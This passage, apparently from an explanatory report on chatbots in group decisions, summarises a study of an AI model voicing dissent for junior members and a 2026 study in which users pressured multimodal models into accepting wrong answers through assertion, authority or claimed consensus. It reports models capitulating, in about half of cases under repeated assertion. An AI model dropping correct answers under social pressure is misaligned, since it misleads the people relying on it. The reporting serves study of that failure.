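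Neither version changed the groups' decisions much, and about 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preference. The model's opposition improved the junior's experience more than the seniors' judgement. Only 12 juniors used each version and all the roles were invented, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The experiment also did not test a model that agreed with the majority, which would presumably have left the junior more isolated, though nobody has measured by how much.

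If seniors ignore a model that disagrees with them, assigning an AI to object may reassure a group without protecting it. The chair could require the group to answer each objection in writing before voting, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether models defer to the senior member or to the group

Group members increasingly share one chatbot instead of each using their own, and its answers may then favour the views of the majority or of whoever has the most authority. The nearest evidence comes from *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that handle images and text. Users pressed the models to accept wrong answers in ways such as plainly stating the answer, appealing to authority or claiming that other people agreed.

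When the user applied pressure once, appealing to authority worked better overall than claiming a consensus, although the reverse was true for two of the models. Under repeated pressure, claiming a consensus worked better. Simply stating the wrong answer worked better than either, and under repeated pressure it succeeded in about 52 per cent of cases.

In a meeting, then, a chair would gain little by telling the chatbot that she is the chair. She could influence it by stating her view as a fact, and so could anyone else who types first. Several colleagues repeating the same opinion might move it further, as claimed agreement did in the test. But each test conversation had one user, who only claimed authority or support. No published study appears to have measured how a chatbot responds when a real chair and finance director disagree in the same conversation.
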